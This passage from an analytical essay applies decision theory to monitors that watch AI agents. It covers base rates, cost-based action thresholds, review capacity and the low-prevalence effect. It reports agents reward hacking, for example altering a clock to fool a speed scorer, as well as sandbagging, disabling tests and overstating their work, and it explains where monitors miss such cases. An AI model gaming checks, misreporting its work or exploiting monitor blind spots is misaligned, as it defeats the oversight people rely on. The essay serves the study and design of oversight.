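These monitors are far better than the example monitor. They also detect more than the 80% of reward hacking and 60% of sandbagging that equal bell curves would predict from their AUCs, probably because many cases were blatant. METR notes that the prompted sandbagging was often obvious and that the monitors seldom gave scores between the two extremes. But the monitors also missed some crude cheating. One agent, told to make a program run faster, altered the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the true time. The monitor gave it a score of 0 and praised the agent's legitimate improvements.

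METR chose a 5% false positive rate because its staff could review about that many false alarms during an evaluation. At that rate, a company with a million sessions a month would have to review 50,000. Better detection also can't raise the predictive value much, because the likelihood ratio can't exceed 20 (100% divided by 5%). At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a monitor that caught every case would still raise 50 false alarms for each real one.

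Newer models have come close to that limit for reward hacking. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated METR's test with models that included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false positive rate, the best of them caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. (Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts.) METR's best monitor had missed 13% of the cheating, so this is a big improvement in detection, but it makes an alarm only slightly more likely to be real. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the odds rise from 1:57 to about 1:50.

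Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every case of misbehaviour, the more false alarms they had to sift through. They concluded that the models they tested couldn't feasibly catch nearly all misbehaviour, but were extremely useful for estimating how common it is. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news article on the study, reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

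That ratio is much better than 50 false alarms per catch, and it is only possible where misbehaviour is fairly common. A monitor that catches nearly all misbehaviour at a 5% false positive rate would reach it at a base rate of about 3%. If misbehaviour occurred in 1 session in 1,000, the same 2,000 catches would come with about 100,000 false alarms.

### How common misbehaviour is

Base rates of a few per cent occur in practice. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organization Transluce. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents. The study looked for overselling and evasion of monitoring. An agent oversells when it overstates to the user how complete or well tested its work is. It evades monitoring when it weakens or skips a check on its work without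 permission, for example by disabling a test that would have blocked its code.

A language model judged each session against a detailed rubric. It counted a case as severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live.

| | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

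The percentages come from the judge's counts, so they include any false alarms it raised and omit any cases it missed. If they are roughly right, the example monitor's alarms would be real much more often at a company whose sessions resemble SWE-chat's than at the company in the example. At a base rate of 2%, about 1 in 9 of them would be real.

But the same judge with the same rubric found almost nothing in Transluce's own sessions, so the rate depends heavily on the setting. An agent can evade a review only where there is one, and many coding sessions have none. According to *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a single user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion in SWE-chat, possibly because that user had written explicit code review rules that the agents could break. Without that user, the rate would have been near 1%. A company would therefore have to sample its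 own sessions rather than rely on the 1.9% figure.

The base rate also depends on which behaviour the company is looking for. The National Research Council noted that far more employees probably tell a secret to someone they shouldn't, "pillow talk" included, than commit espionage. Reports from AI companies show a similar gap. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations raised a moderate-severity alarm, and many of those were OpenAI's own staff testing the system. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming, where an agent pursues a hidden plan. The moderate alarms amount to at most about 1 in 10,000 sessions, compared with nearly 1 in 50 for severe overselling in SWE-chat.

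OpenAI's figures also show that a monitor can have a false positive rate far below 5%, because a monitor that raises alarms on fewer than 1 session in 10,000 can't have a false positive rate much higher than that. It's harder to tell how much the monitor misses. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every incident that employees reported separately, which is encouraging, but employees and the monitor could both easily miss a well-hidden back door.

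Filtering people before a test also changes the base rate. Police usually give a polygraph test only to people they already suspect, so the odds of guilt are higher before the test begins. If half of those suspects are guilty, and the test has an AUC of 0.80 and catches half of the liars, 81% of the people who fail are lying. The committee put the figure at 0.4% for the same test in a workforce with 1 spy in 1,000.

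A company can do something similar with its agents. Suppose that half of all misbehaviour happens in the 2% of sessions in which an agent can change live payment software. The base rate in those sessions is then 2.5% instead of 0.1%, and the odds that an alarm from the example monitor is real improve from 1:161 to about 1:6. The company has to accept that it won't look at the other half of the misbehaviour. It also has to check that the monitor's error rates are the same in those sessions, since honest work on payment code may look more suspicious than other honest work.

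If a filter such as a scanner blocks crude attempts at misbehaviour before they reach the monitor, the remaining attempts are rarer and harder to recognize. The company is safer overall, but each alarm from the monitor is less likely to be correct than it was without the scanner.

This table gives the share of alarms that are real for three monitors at different base rates of misbehaviour. The strict monitor detects 80% of misbehaviour with a 0.08% false positive rate, so about half of its alarms are real when 1 in 1,000 cases is misbehaviour.

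| Base rate | Example monitor | METR's best monitor for reward hacking | Strict monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 41% | 66% | 99% |
| 1 in 50 | 11% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% | 1.7% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.006% | 0.02% | 1% |

### The unknown rate of deliberate sabotage

Nobody knows which row of the table applies to deliberate sabotage. METR found no natural sandbagging to put in its dataset, and OpenAI's monitor raised no alarms at the highest level. Both results suggest that sabotage is rare, but they cover only sabotage that the searchers could recognize. If a monitor catches 1 saboteur in 10, the true rate could be ten times what its alarms suggest, and if it catches none, the absence of alarms is no evidence about the rate. Measuring the share a monitor catches would require examples of natural sabotage, and METR's prompted examples may be less subtle than those. METR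 also warns that the share of bad runs in MALT is not a useful estimate of how often agents misbehave.

The polygraph committee had the same difficulty and wrote that the base rate is never really known in any kind of screening, but it could at least set rough limits. The FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history, and even if there were ten times as many major threats as the press had reported, they would still be very rare.

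It's harder to argue this way about AI agents. We learn little about one employee from another's decision to spy, but a million sessions may all run on copies of one model. If that model tends to sabotage a certain kind of task, it may do so whenever the task comes up. A rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean that every model occasionally sabotages a session, or that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the company has deployed a model that does it regularly. Past sessions are also a poor guide once the company switches to a new model or gives the old one new work.

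The committee responded by publishing curves that readers could use with whatever base rate they thought plausible. A company can do the same for sabotage and see how much the result depends on its guess. If the rate is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, its engineers will have to check about 16,000 false alarms from the example monitor for each real one, and 100 from the strict monitor.

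## How costs set the point at which an alarm justifies action

Whether 161 false alarms are too many for one real case depends on how the engineers respond to each alarm and how much harm a real case would cause. If they only spend an hour reading a log, and the real case is a back door in payment software, finding it may be worth 161 wasted hours. If they stop the agent every time, the same monitor could cost the company more than it saves.

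### The action threshold

Let B be the net benefit of acting on a real case, which is the harm prevented minus the cost of acting. Let C be the cost of acting on a harmless case. B and C are the profit and loss in Peirce's "utility of the method". B is an average, so it allows for the chance that the action fails. If stopping the agent prevents the damage only half the time, B includes only half of the damage.

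Now let q be the probability that a particular case is real, given everything the engineer knows. Acting gains B with probability q and loses C with probability 1 − q, so on average it gains:

qB − (1 − q)C

Doing nothing gains zero. Acting is therefore better when qB > (1 − q)C. Moving the terms with q to one side gives q(B + C) > C, and so:

act if q > C/(B + C)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Dividing qB > (1 − q)C by (1 − q)C gives the same rule in odds:

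act if q/(1 − q) × B/C > 1

B/C is the cost ratio, the number of false alarms that one catch is worth. If the ratio is 1, the engineer should act only on cases that are more likely real than not. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), a study of AI code review, gives the example of a reviewer for whom accepting a faulty patch is ten times as bad as rejecting a good one. That reviewer should reject a patch when the probability that it is faulty exceeds 1/11, or about 9%.

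According to the same study, a change in costs should change the threshold for acting but not the estimated probability. An engineer who dreads back doors has good reason to investigate at a lower probability, but if she also rates every session as more suspicious, she counts her dread twice.

Doctors roughly follow the rule without calculating. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing*, they may treat malaria even when it isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

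### When an alarm changes the decision

Suppose that acting on a real case saves the company the equivalent of 500 hours of an engineer's time. A second look at the log takes one hour, so its cost ratio is 500. Suspending the agent loses 25 hours of work, so its cost ratio is 20.

After an alarm from the example monitor, the odds of a real case are 1 to 161. For the second look, 500/161 is 3.1, which is above 1, so the engineer should read the log. For suspension, 20/161 is 0.12, which is below 1, so the engineer should not suspend the agent on the alarm alone. On average, reading the log gains about 2 hours per alarm, and suspending the agent loses about 22.

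A session without an alarm has odds of 1 to 1,375, so a second look isn't worthwhile, because 500/1,375 is 0.36, which is less than 1. The engineer should therefore take a second look at the log only if there is an alarm. Suspension is a mistake with or without one.

The example monitor's alarm changes the decision only if the cost ratio is between about 160 and 1,380. Below that range the company should act on no session, and above it on every session, so in either case it could decide just as well without the monitor. Doctors apply the same standard to tests. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, a test is useful only if the result is likely to influence how they manage the patient.

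The top of the window is 8.5 times the bottom because the example monitor's alarm has an odds ratio of 8.5. A different base rate moves the window up or down, but only a more accurate monitor widens it. At the same base rate, METR's best monitor for reward hacking would have a window from 57 to 7,300, so suspension, with a ratio of 20, would still fall below it. The strict monitor described earlier has a window from about 1 to 5,000, which includes 20, so its alarms would justify suspension.

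An alarm that is usually right can still fail to justify action. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied monitors for simulated robot arms, which a model controls by turning camera images and written instructions into movements. When a monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped, reset and tried the task again. This saves time if the attempt would have failed, but wastes a reset and a repeat if it would have succeeded. The researchers assigned a cost of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to the running time of a typical successful attempt.

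In one set of tests, the arm failed 14% of the time. A monitor that checked for lack of progress caught 88% of the failures and interrupted 7% of the successes, so about two-thirds of its alarms were real. But the alarms came late, when stopping could save little time. The cost ratio was therefore about 0.07, which puts the action threshold at 93%. Acting on the alarms would have been worthwhile only if the monitor had interrupted no more than 1% of the successful attempts. Even for a detector that caught every failure immediately, the limit would have been only about 3%.

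An alarm with a 0.6% chance of being real can justify an hour of reading, while one with a 66% chance doesn't justify resetting the robot. The robot result depends on the cost ratio, though. All the failures were timeouts in a simulator, where a failing arm breaks nothing. The ratio would be higher for an arm that might drop something expensive.

### Where to put the cut-off

The window from 160 to 1,380 takes the 5% cut-off as given, but the developers can move it. Suppose they lower it slightly. The detection rate rises by a small amount, and each extra catch gains B. The false positive rate rises too, and each extra false alarm costs C. With p as the base rate, lowering the cut-off further is worthwhile as long as:

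p × B × (rise in detection rate) > (1 − p) × C × (rise in false positive rate)

The rise in the detection rate divided by the rise in the false positive rate is the slope of the ROC curve. The best cut-off is where the two sides are equal:

slope = ((1 − p)/p) × (C/B)

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, derives this rule for regulators who have to decide whether to allow a new technology, and solves it for bell curves of equal width. In the notation used here, the solution is:

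best cut-off = d'/2 + (1/d') × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (C/B)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a second look at the example monitor's sessions, the required slope is 999/500, or about 2. The best cut-off is then 0.58 + 0.60 = 1.18, well below the 1.645 that gives 5% false positives. The monitor now catches 49% of the real cases and flags 12% of the harmless ones.

Over a million sessions, the old cut-off gains 310 × 500 hours and loses 49,950, for a net gain of about 105,000 hours. The new one gains 490 × 500 and loses about 120,000, for a net gain of about 125,000. That is nearly a fifth more, even though the number of false alarms per catch has gone up from 161 to about 240. (It also assumes that the company has enough engineers to read all those logs.)

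The odds of 1 to 161 are an average over all the alarms, including some with very high scores. Sessions that only just reach the 5% cut-off have odds of about 1 to 290. At a cost ratio of 500, these less reliable alarms are still well worth reading, and so are sessions that score a little lower. The engineers should stop at the score where the odds fall to 1 to 500.

The best cut-off depends on the logarithm of the cost ratio, so a tenfold change in the ratio moves the cut-off by 2.3/d'. That is two standard deviations for the example monitor, enough to turn a strict setting into a loose one, but 0.6 standard deviations for a monitor with a separation of 4. People who rely on a weak monitor therefore have more reason to think carefully about costs.

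Medicine has recognised this principle since at least 1975, when McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein noted in *Primer on Certain Elements of Medical Decision Making* that a doctor's best cut-off depends on whether the concern is health, money or the information in the test. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", and argues that a system is badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold when the stakes change. A monitor that ships with a fixed 5% setting would fail that requirement.

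### Doing nothing, testing or acting at once

So far the engineer has had to choose between acting and not acting. Doctors usually have a third choice, to order a test first. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer worked out when each choice is best, replacing the single action threshold with two. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test and follow the result.

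De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, set out the derivation. At the testing threshold, a positive result only just raises the probability to the action threshold. At the test-treatment threshold, a negative result only just lowers it to the action threshold. In odds, each is the action threshold divided by a likelihood ratio:

testing threshold = (C/B) / (likelihood ratio of an alarm)

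test-treatment threshold = (C/B) / (likelihood ratio of no alarm)

For suspending the agent, C/B is 1/20. Solving the cost-ratio window for the base rate shows that an alarm from the example monitor justifies suspension when the base rate is between 0.8% and 6.4% (odds of 1 to 124 and 1 to 14.5). Across all the company's sessions, the base rate is 0.1%, so an alarm alone doesn't justify suspension. In sessions where the agent can change live payment software, the base rate is 2.5%, so an alarm does justify it. If the base rate in those sessions rose above 6.4%, the company should suspend the agent without waiting for an alarm or, more sensibly, not give it that work.

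These thresholds are calculated as if the test were free. De Rooij and colleagues warn that a costly or harmful test may not be worth doing even between the two thresholds, especially just above the lower one. A monitor that uses a large language model to read every session is costly. At the 5% setting, the example monitor saves about 105,000 hours per million sessions, or about six minutes per session. If running it costs more per session than an engineer earns in six minutes, the company is better off without it.

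De Rooij and colleagues also found that the treatment thresholds doctors set by instinct differ widely from calculated ones. In one study, 28 health workers in Rwanda put their threshold for treating tuberculosis at 52.5%. When the researchers calculated it from the harms of the disease and of the treatment, they got about 3%. In a second study, with 242 participants in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the threshold was 25% by instinct and between 2% and 6% by calculation.

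A threshold of 52.5% corresponds to a cost ratio of 0.9. Taken literally, this means the Rwandan health workers thought that treating a healthy person was slightly worse than leaving someone with tuberculosis untreated. They might reject that if asked, but the formula may also leave out things that matter to them, such as the strain on a clinic or the regret a doctor feels after harming a patient who wasn't ill. Adding cost and regret raised the calculated threshold in Rwanda from 2.8% to 11.9%, but made little difference in the second study.

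Doctors lower their threshold for treatment when delay is dangerous. In a South African study that used invented patients with HIV, doctors were willing to treat an unstable hospital patient at a 3.4% probability of tuberculosis, but wanted about 80% for a stable one. But *The threshold model revisited* reports that few clinicians use the model at the bedside and that they often act above or below the threshold it prescribes. A company that asks its engineers how sure they would need to be before acting should expect similarly unreliable answers. It will probably learn more by asking what losses a false alarm would cause and a correct one would prevent.

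### Net benefit and decision curves

Often nobody can agree on a single cost ratio, or different users have different ones. In 2006, Vickers and Elkin, in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed to calculate a test's value for a whole range of thresholds and plot the results. Their measure is net benefit:

net benefit = p × (detection rate) − (1 − p) × (false positive rate) × (C/B)

Net benefit counts each correct alarm as 1 and converts false alarms into the same unit. A net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding 7 real cases per 100 people with no false alarms.

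*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses the example of men with a raised level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. Suppose 10% of them have an aggressive cancer. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10% and a cost ratio of 9. A test that detects 40% of the cancers and gives a false alarm for 10% of the other men has a net benefit of 0.04 − 0.09/9 = 0.03. Biopsying everyone has a net benefit of zero at this threshold, because the gains and losses cancel out.

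They compare this test with a statistical model that has an AUC of 0.79, the same as the example monitor. At thresholds above about 2% or 3%, the model does better than the test and better than biopsying everyone or no one. A patient worried enough about cancer to have a lower threshold should go straight to a biopsy. At a threshold of 10%, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 biopsies per 100 men without missing any aggressive cancers. They don't plot thresholds above 20% because they think no reasonable patient or doctor would wait for a risk that high before choosing a biopsy.

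Here is the same analysis for the example monitor. Each score is the number of real cases caught per million sessions, after subtracting the false alarms. Acting on no session always scores zero.

| Cost ratio | Action threshold | Act on every session | Act on alarms, 5% cut-off | Act on alarms, best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | −48,950 | −2,190 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 1.0% | −8,990 | −190 | 28 |
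| 500 | 0.2% | −1,000 | 210 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 260 | 440 |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 800 | 300 | 820 |

With the best cut-off, the monitor never does worse than the two simple policies, but at the extremes it hardly does better. At a ratio of 20, the best cut-off raises about 40 alarms per million sessions and catches two or three real cases, and even that result relies on the far tail of the bell curve. At a ratio of 5,000, the best cut-off flags nearly 80% of the harmless sessions, and acting on every session would be worth more than twice as much as using the 5% cut-off.

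Vickers and colleagues also show how to include the cost of the test. They ask how many patients a doctor would put through a perfect test to find one real case, and subtract the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. At a cost ratio of 500 and the 5% cut-off, the example monitor's net benefit is 210 per million, or about 1 in 4,800. The monitor is therefore worth running only if the company would run a perfect one on at least 4,800 sessions to find one case of misbehaviour.

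### Setting a false alarm budget instead

Many developers choose an alarm threshold without putting a number on the harm from misbehaviour. They fix the highest acceptable false positive rate and then catch as many real cases as possible within it, an approach that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed in the 1930s. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), for example, calibrates its monitor to limit the probability of flagging a safe response at any point while the model is writing it.

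*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) compares two ways to choose an alarm policy. A developer can maximize the detection rate subject to a limit on false alarms, or can assign a benefit to each catch and a cost to each false alarm and maximize the difference, minus the cost of monitoring. The limit is easier to set, because a company usually knows how many alarms its staff can read but seldom knows what a catch is worth. If staff time really is fixed, a limit is a sensible way to allocate it.

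But a false positive budget also implies a cost ratio. For the example monitor, a 5% false positive rate is the best choice only if that ratio is about 290. If the base rate were 2% instead of 0.1%, the ratio would have to be about 14. A company that uses the 5% setting in both places is treating a catch as worth about a twentieth as much where misbehaviour is more common, which is probably not what anyone intended.

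Meeting a false alarm budget also doesn't show that a monitor catches anything. A monitor that never raises an alarm meets any such budget, and its net benefit is zero. Gao tested a probe that predicted whether an agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The probe had an AUC of 0.922, but at the cut-off chosen in advance for a 5% false alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent went on to obey the instructions at least once in ten attempts. Gao considers 38 cases too few for a firm conclusion.

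### The prices hidden in accuracy scores

A developer who picks a monitor or a cut-off by an accuracy score also makes a judgement about costs, usually without noticing.

Youden's index is the detection rate minus the false positive rate, the same quantity as Peirce's first measure. It is highest where the slope of the ROC curve is 1. By the slope rule, that cut-off is best only if B/C equals (1 − p)/p. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a developer who maximizes the index is treating one catch as worth 999 false alarms, and the example monitor would flag 28% of harmless sessions. A developer who chose the same cut-off on the balanced test set would be treating one catch as worth one false alarm.

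The AUC averages over all false positive rates, half of which are above 50%. At those rates, the example monitor's cut-offs suit only people for whom a catch is worth more than about 1,900 false alarms. Improving a monitor there can raise its AUC without making it more useful to an engineer with a cost ratio of 500. The AUC also doesn't measure whether the stated probabilities are right. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every patient's predicted risk by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer would be told his risk was 4% and might decline a biopsy.

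F-scores combine the detection rate and the predictive value into one number. The common F1 score weights them equally, while F0.5 gives more weight to the predictive value. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of monitors for agents that test computer security, does not rank monitors by F1 alone, because a miss lets the agent attack a system it had no permission to touch, while a false alarm only sends a legitimate command to a human. *ScopeJudge* instead recommends two settings, one that keeps detection high at low cost and one that raises detection as far as possible before false alarms become excessive.

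Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, did use an F-score. Extra training on narrow material, such as bad medical advice, can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Their monitor reads the model's internal activity during this training, predicts the share of its answers that would be misaligned, and raises an alarm when the prediction exceeds a threshold. They chose the threshold with F0.5:

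| Threshold | F0.5 | Dangerous versions missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.6% | 16.0% | 1.4% |
| 6% | 93.4% | 8.4% | 2.2% |

The score favoured 5%, but they used 6% because it missed far fewer dangerous versions. The final choice therefore rested on a judgement about costs that the score didn't include. That judgement seems right, since an alarm only triggers a fuller test of the model's behaviour.

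F0.5 implies a relative weight for false alarms and misses. Adding one more alarm raises the score only if the probability that the case is real exceeds F/1.25, where F is the current score. At a score of 0.936, that minimum is 75%, so F0.5 counts a false alarm as three times as bad as a miss. At a score of 0.5, the minimum is only 40%, so the weight changes with the monitor's accuracy even though a miss is just as harmful. This calculation assumes that the labels stay fixed when the cut-off changes. Nghiem and colleagues' threshold also defined which versions counted as dangerous, so the calculation fits their case only loosely.

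These hidden costs can reverse a judgement about whether a monitor is good enough. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues judged their robot monitors by five measures of accuracy and timing, three of them versions of the AUC. The monitors did well in 61 of 75 comparisons on these measures. But when the researchers compared the cost of acting on the alarms with the cost of never intervening, acting did not cost less in any of 15 comparisons. The 75 comparisons overlap, so they aren't independent tests, but the gap between the two results is too wide to dismiss. When the researchers instead chose the cut-offs to minimise cost, the chosen cut-off raised no alarms on new data in five of eight configurations.

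### Harms that seem to have no price

The rule requires a number for B. Some people object that the worst outcomes, such as an agent causing mass deaths or permanently escaping human control, can't be given a number. Others object that any honest number would be so large that the rule would justify acting on anything. If B is a trillion hours, the action threshold is practically zero, and under the rule the company should stop every agent whatever the monitor's score.

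Psychologists call values that people refuse to trade off "protected values". Kaivanto argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle, which forbid a technology until its makers have shown it to be safe, treat avoiding harm as a protected value. Strong versions of the opposing "innovation principle" treat progress the same way. If either side assigns an infinite cost to the outcome it fears, evidence can't change its decision. If both do, the cost ratio is infinity divided by infinity, and the rule gives no answer. Kaivanto concludes that the costs must be finite for the decision to make sense.

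A company that runs an agent has accepted some risk, so it can't avoid the problem by refusing to name a price. Acting on an alarm may also carry serious risks. Kaivanto's example is the phase-out of CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer. Some of the substitutes were toxic to laboratory animals, and some were many times more expensive, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. Such side effects belong in both B and C. A company might mistakenly suspend an agent that was fixing a security hole, so both sides of the ratio can include a very large harm.

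The engineers don't need an exact figure for B, either. They can calculate how large it would have to be to change the decision. If suspending the agent loses 25 hours of work, doing so after an alarm from the example monitor is justified when the harm from a real case would exceed 161 × 25, or about 4,000 hours of work. That is eight times the original estimate of 500. Suspending sessions without an alarm would be justified only if the harm exceeded about 34,000 hours, or some 17 years of one person's work. People who can't agree on exactly how much harm a back door would do may well agree on whether it exceeds 4,000 hours.

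Engineers who can't settle on one cost ratio for a second look can use a range. Suppose some think the ratio is 200 and others say 1,000. Both figures are inside the window where they should read the log after an alarm and leave other sessions alone. If the estimates ran from 50 to 1,000, the disagreement would matter because 50 is outside the window, and the engineers would know they need to narrow the range.

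Sometimes the main obstacle is the rarity of the harm, not the relative severity of the two possible errors. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. If the harm would show up in 1 test in 100, the regulator needs at least 915 tests without a failure before allowing the release. If it would show up in 1 in 10,000, the same regulator needs at least 92,097, and only the first number is easy to reach with current practice.

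If B is catastrophic, the cost ratio could still be above the window. The rule then requires acting on every case, and I see no reason to call that absurd. For an agent that could shut down a power grid, this might mean that a person approves each command or that the agent has no access to the grid. Under the rule, the lack of an alarm from a weak monitor does not justify leaving such an agent alone.

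Reducing C is often easier than settling B. If the company can pause a session and resume it an hour later, instead of discarding the work, the cost ratio rises from 20 to 500 and the alarm becomes worth acting on. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues made a similar change, replacing the full reset with a short recovery movement after which the arm carried on. This reduced the extra cost of acting on alarms by a factor of between 3 and 13, but their main tests still did not show that any monitor was better than never intervening. Reversible actions also let the company change its mind when it learns more, an advantage economists call option value.

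Kaivanto's model also shows when a regulator should wait for better evidence. If wrongly stopping a technology would cause a much smaller loss than wrongly allowing it, the regulator should stop it at once. If the loss would be much larger, the regulator should allow it at once. Between these extremes, the best policy is to "wait and monitor" and base the decision on the evidence that comes in.

The better the evidence, the wider this middle range is. Kaivanto counts a policy as "at once" when the best point on the ROC curve lies within 0.004 of a corner, where the decision-maker acts on everything or on nothing. By that standard, the example monitor's middle range runs from a cost ratio of about 24 to about 42,000 if the developers can move the cut-off. For a monitor with a separation of only 0.2, it shrinks to between about 570 and 1,750. With no separation, it disappears, and people with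 even slightly different views of the costs end up at opposite extremes. Kaivanto suggests this is one reason debates about AI become polarized when the public stops trusting the science.

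## What happens after an alarm

The net benefit calculations assume that an engineer reads each alarm, recognizes a real case and acts in time. But she may never open the log, may see nothing wrong in it, or may find the back door a day after the code went live. The company then suffers the same damage as if it had no monitor.

### More alarms than anyone can read

Review capacity is the number of alarms that people can examine properly in a given time. Suppose the company runs 100,000 sessions a day, of which about 100 are real cases. The example monitor raises about 5,000 alarms a day, and about 31 of them are real. Reading the log for every alarm, at an hour each, would take more than 600 full-time engineers. The company has 25, who can read 200 logs a day between them.

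This is what happens to the 100 real cases, with the strict monitor from earlier (80% detection, 0.08% false positives) for comparison:

| | Alarms read | Real cases read | Real cases flagged but unread | Real cases with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example monitor, 200 alarms at random | 200 of 5,000 | 1 | 30 | 69 |
| Example monitor, 200 highest scores | 200 of 5,000 | 4 | 27 | 69 |
| Example monitor, enough engineers for every alarm | 5,000 | 31 | 0 | 69 |
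| Strict monitor | all 160 | 80 | 0 | 20 |

Reviewing the alarms with the highest scores first more than triples the amount of misbehaviour the engineers find. Even then, the company detects only 4% of misbehaviour, although the monitor detects 31%.

The effective cut-off is now the score of the 200th alarm, so lowering the official one would only add alarms that nobody will read. The next alarm has odds of about 1 to 70 of being real. If a catch is worth 500 hours of reading, one more hour of reading would gain about 6 hours net, on average. By its own estimate of what a catch is worth, the company should be hiring reviewers, and if it doesn't want to, it probably doesn't believe the estimate.

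Pausing every flagged session until someone reads its log wouldn't work either, because about 4,800 more sessions would get stuck every day. The company could pause only the 200 sessions with the highest scores, or have a second model check the alarms first, though the second model may make the same mistakes as the monitor.

### Reviewers miss what they seldom see

So far the engineers have recognized every real case they read. Research on visual search suggests that they will miss some, and that they will miss a larger share when real cases are rare.

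In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search images of artificial baggage. As *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts, the share of targets the volunteers missed rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, also found it in millions of searches by people playing a game. The players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, they spotted these 30 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

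Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a large hospital. They spread the mammograms over nine months, so that only about 1% of the images the radiologists saw showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 images in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

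One explanation is that people who rarely see a target demand more evidence before they report one, which is like raising a monitor's cut-off. The radiologists raised fewer false alarms in normal work (20%) than in the study session (27%), but the difference was not statistically significant. A stricter cut-off also doesn't seem to explain all of the missed cancers. If readers' suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for cases with and without cancer, a reader who caught 88% of cancers with 27% false positives should still catch about 83% with 20%, but the radiologists caught 70%. This suggests that they were also searching less well, but the evidence is weak because there were only 50 cancers and the study compared a laboratory session with real work.

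Searchers may also give up too soon or stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people searching for targets that were present 10% or 50% of the time. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention.

The 30% miss rate comes from people scanning pictures, so it doesn't estimate how much an engineer would miss when following a sequence of actions in an agent's log. But real cases are similarly rare among the alarms she reviews. Only about 2% of the 200 highest-scoring alarms are real, and 0.6% of alarms chosen at random. With the strict monitor, half of the alarms would be real. A more accurate monitor may therefore both flag more real cases and make reviewers better at recognizing them.

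### Planting known cases

The low-prevalence effect is hard to get rid of. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed remedies, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they haven't looked at yet. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, and only one increased the detection of rare targets. That remedy interrupted the search with bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms.

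Becker and colleagues tested a version that would be easier to use at work. They had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the trials. In one condition, they scattered 50 extra trials among the real ones. Each extra trial contained a T, which the computer pointed out after the student answered. Students found more of the real targets in that condition, and false alarms stayed at about 2% or less. In another experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. The benefit seems to come from making targets appear more common, not from the feedback alone.

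Many airports already do something like this. Their X-ray systems insert an image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, notify the screener afterwards that the threat was artificial, and record who missed it.

A company could plant known bad sessions among the alarms its engineers read. With 20 planted sessions a day, about 12% of the logs they open would contain misbehaviour instead of 2%. These would replace the 20 lowest-scoring alarms, which contain about two real cases a week. In return, the company would learn what share of bad sessions its reviewers miss, which it has no other good way to find out. But if it plants only crude password thefts, the reviewers will probably get better at finding those in particular. Planting also may not be the best use of the reviewers' time, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting did no better than having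 two people read every image.

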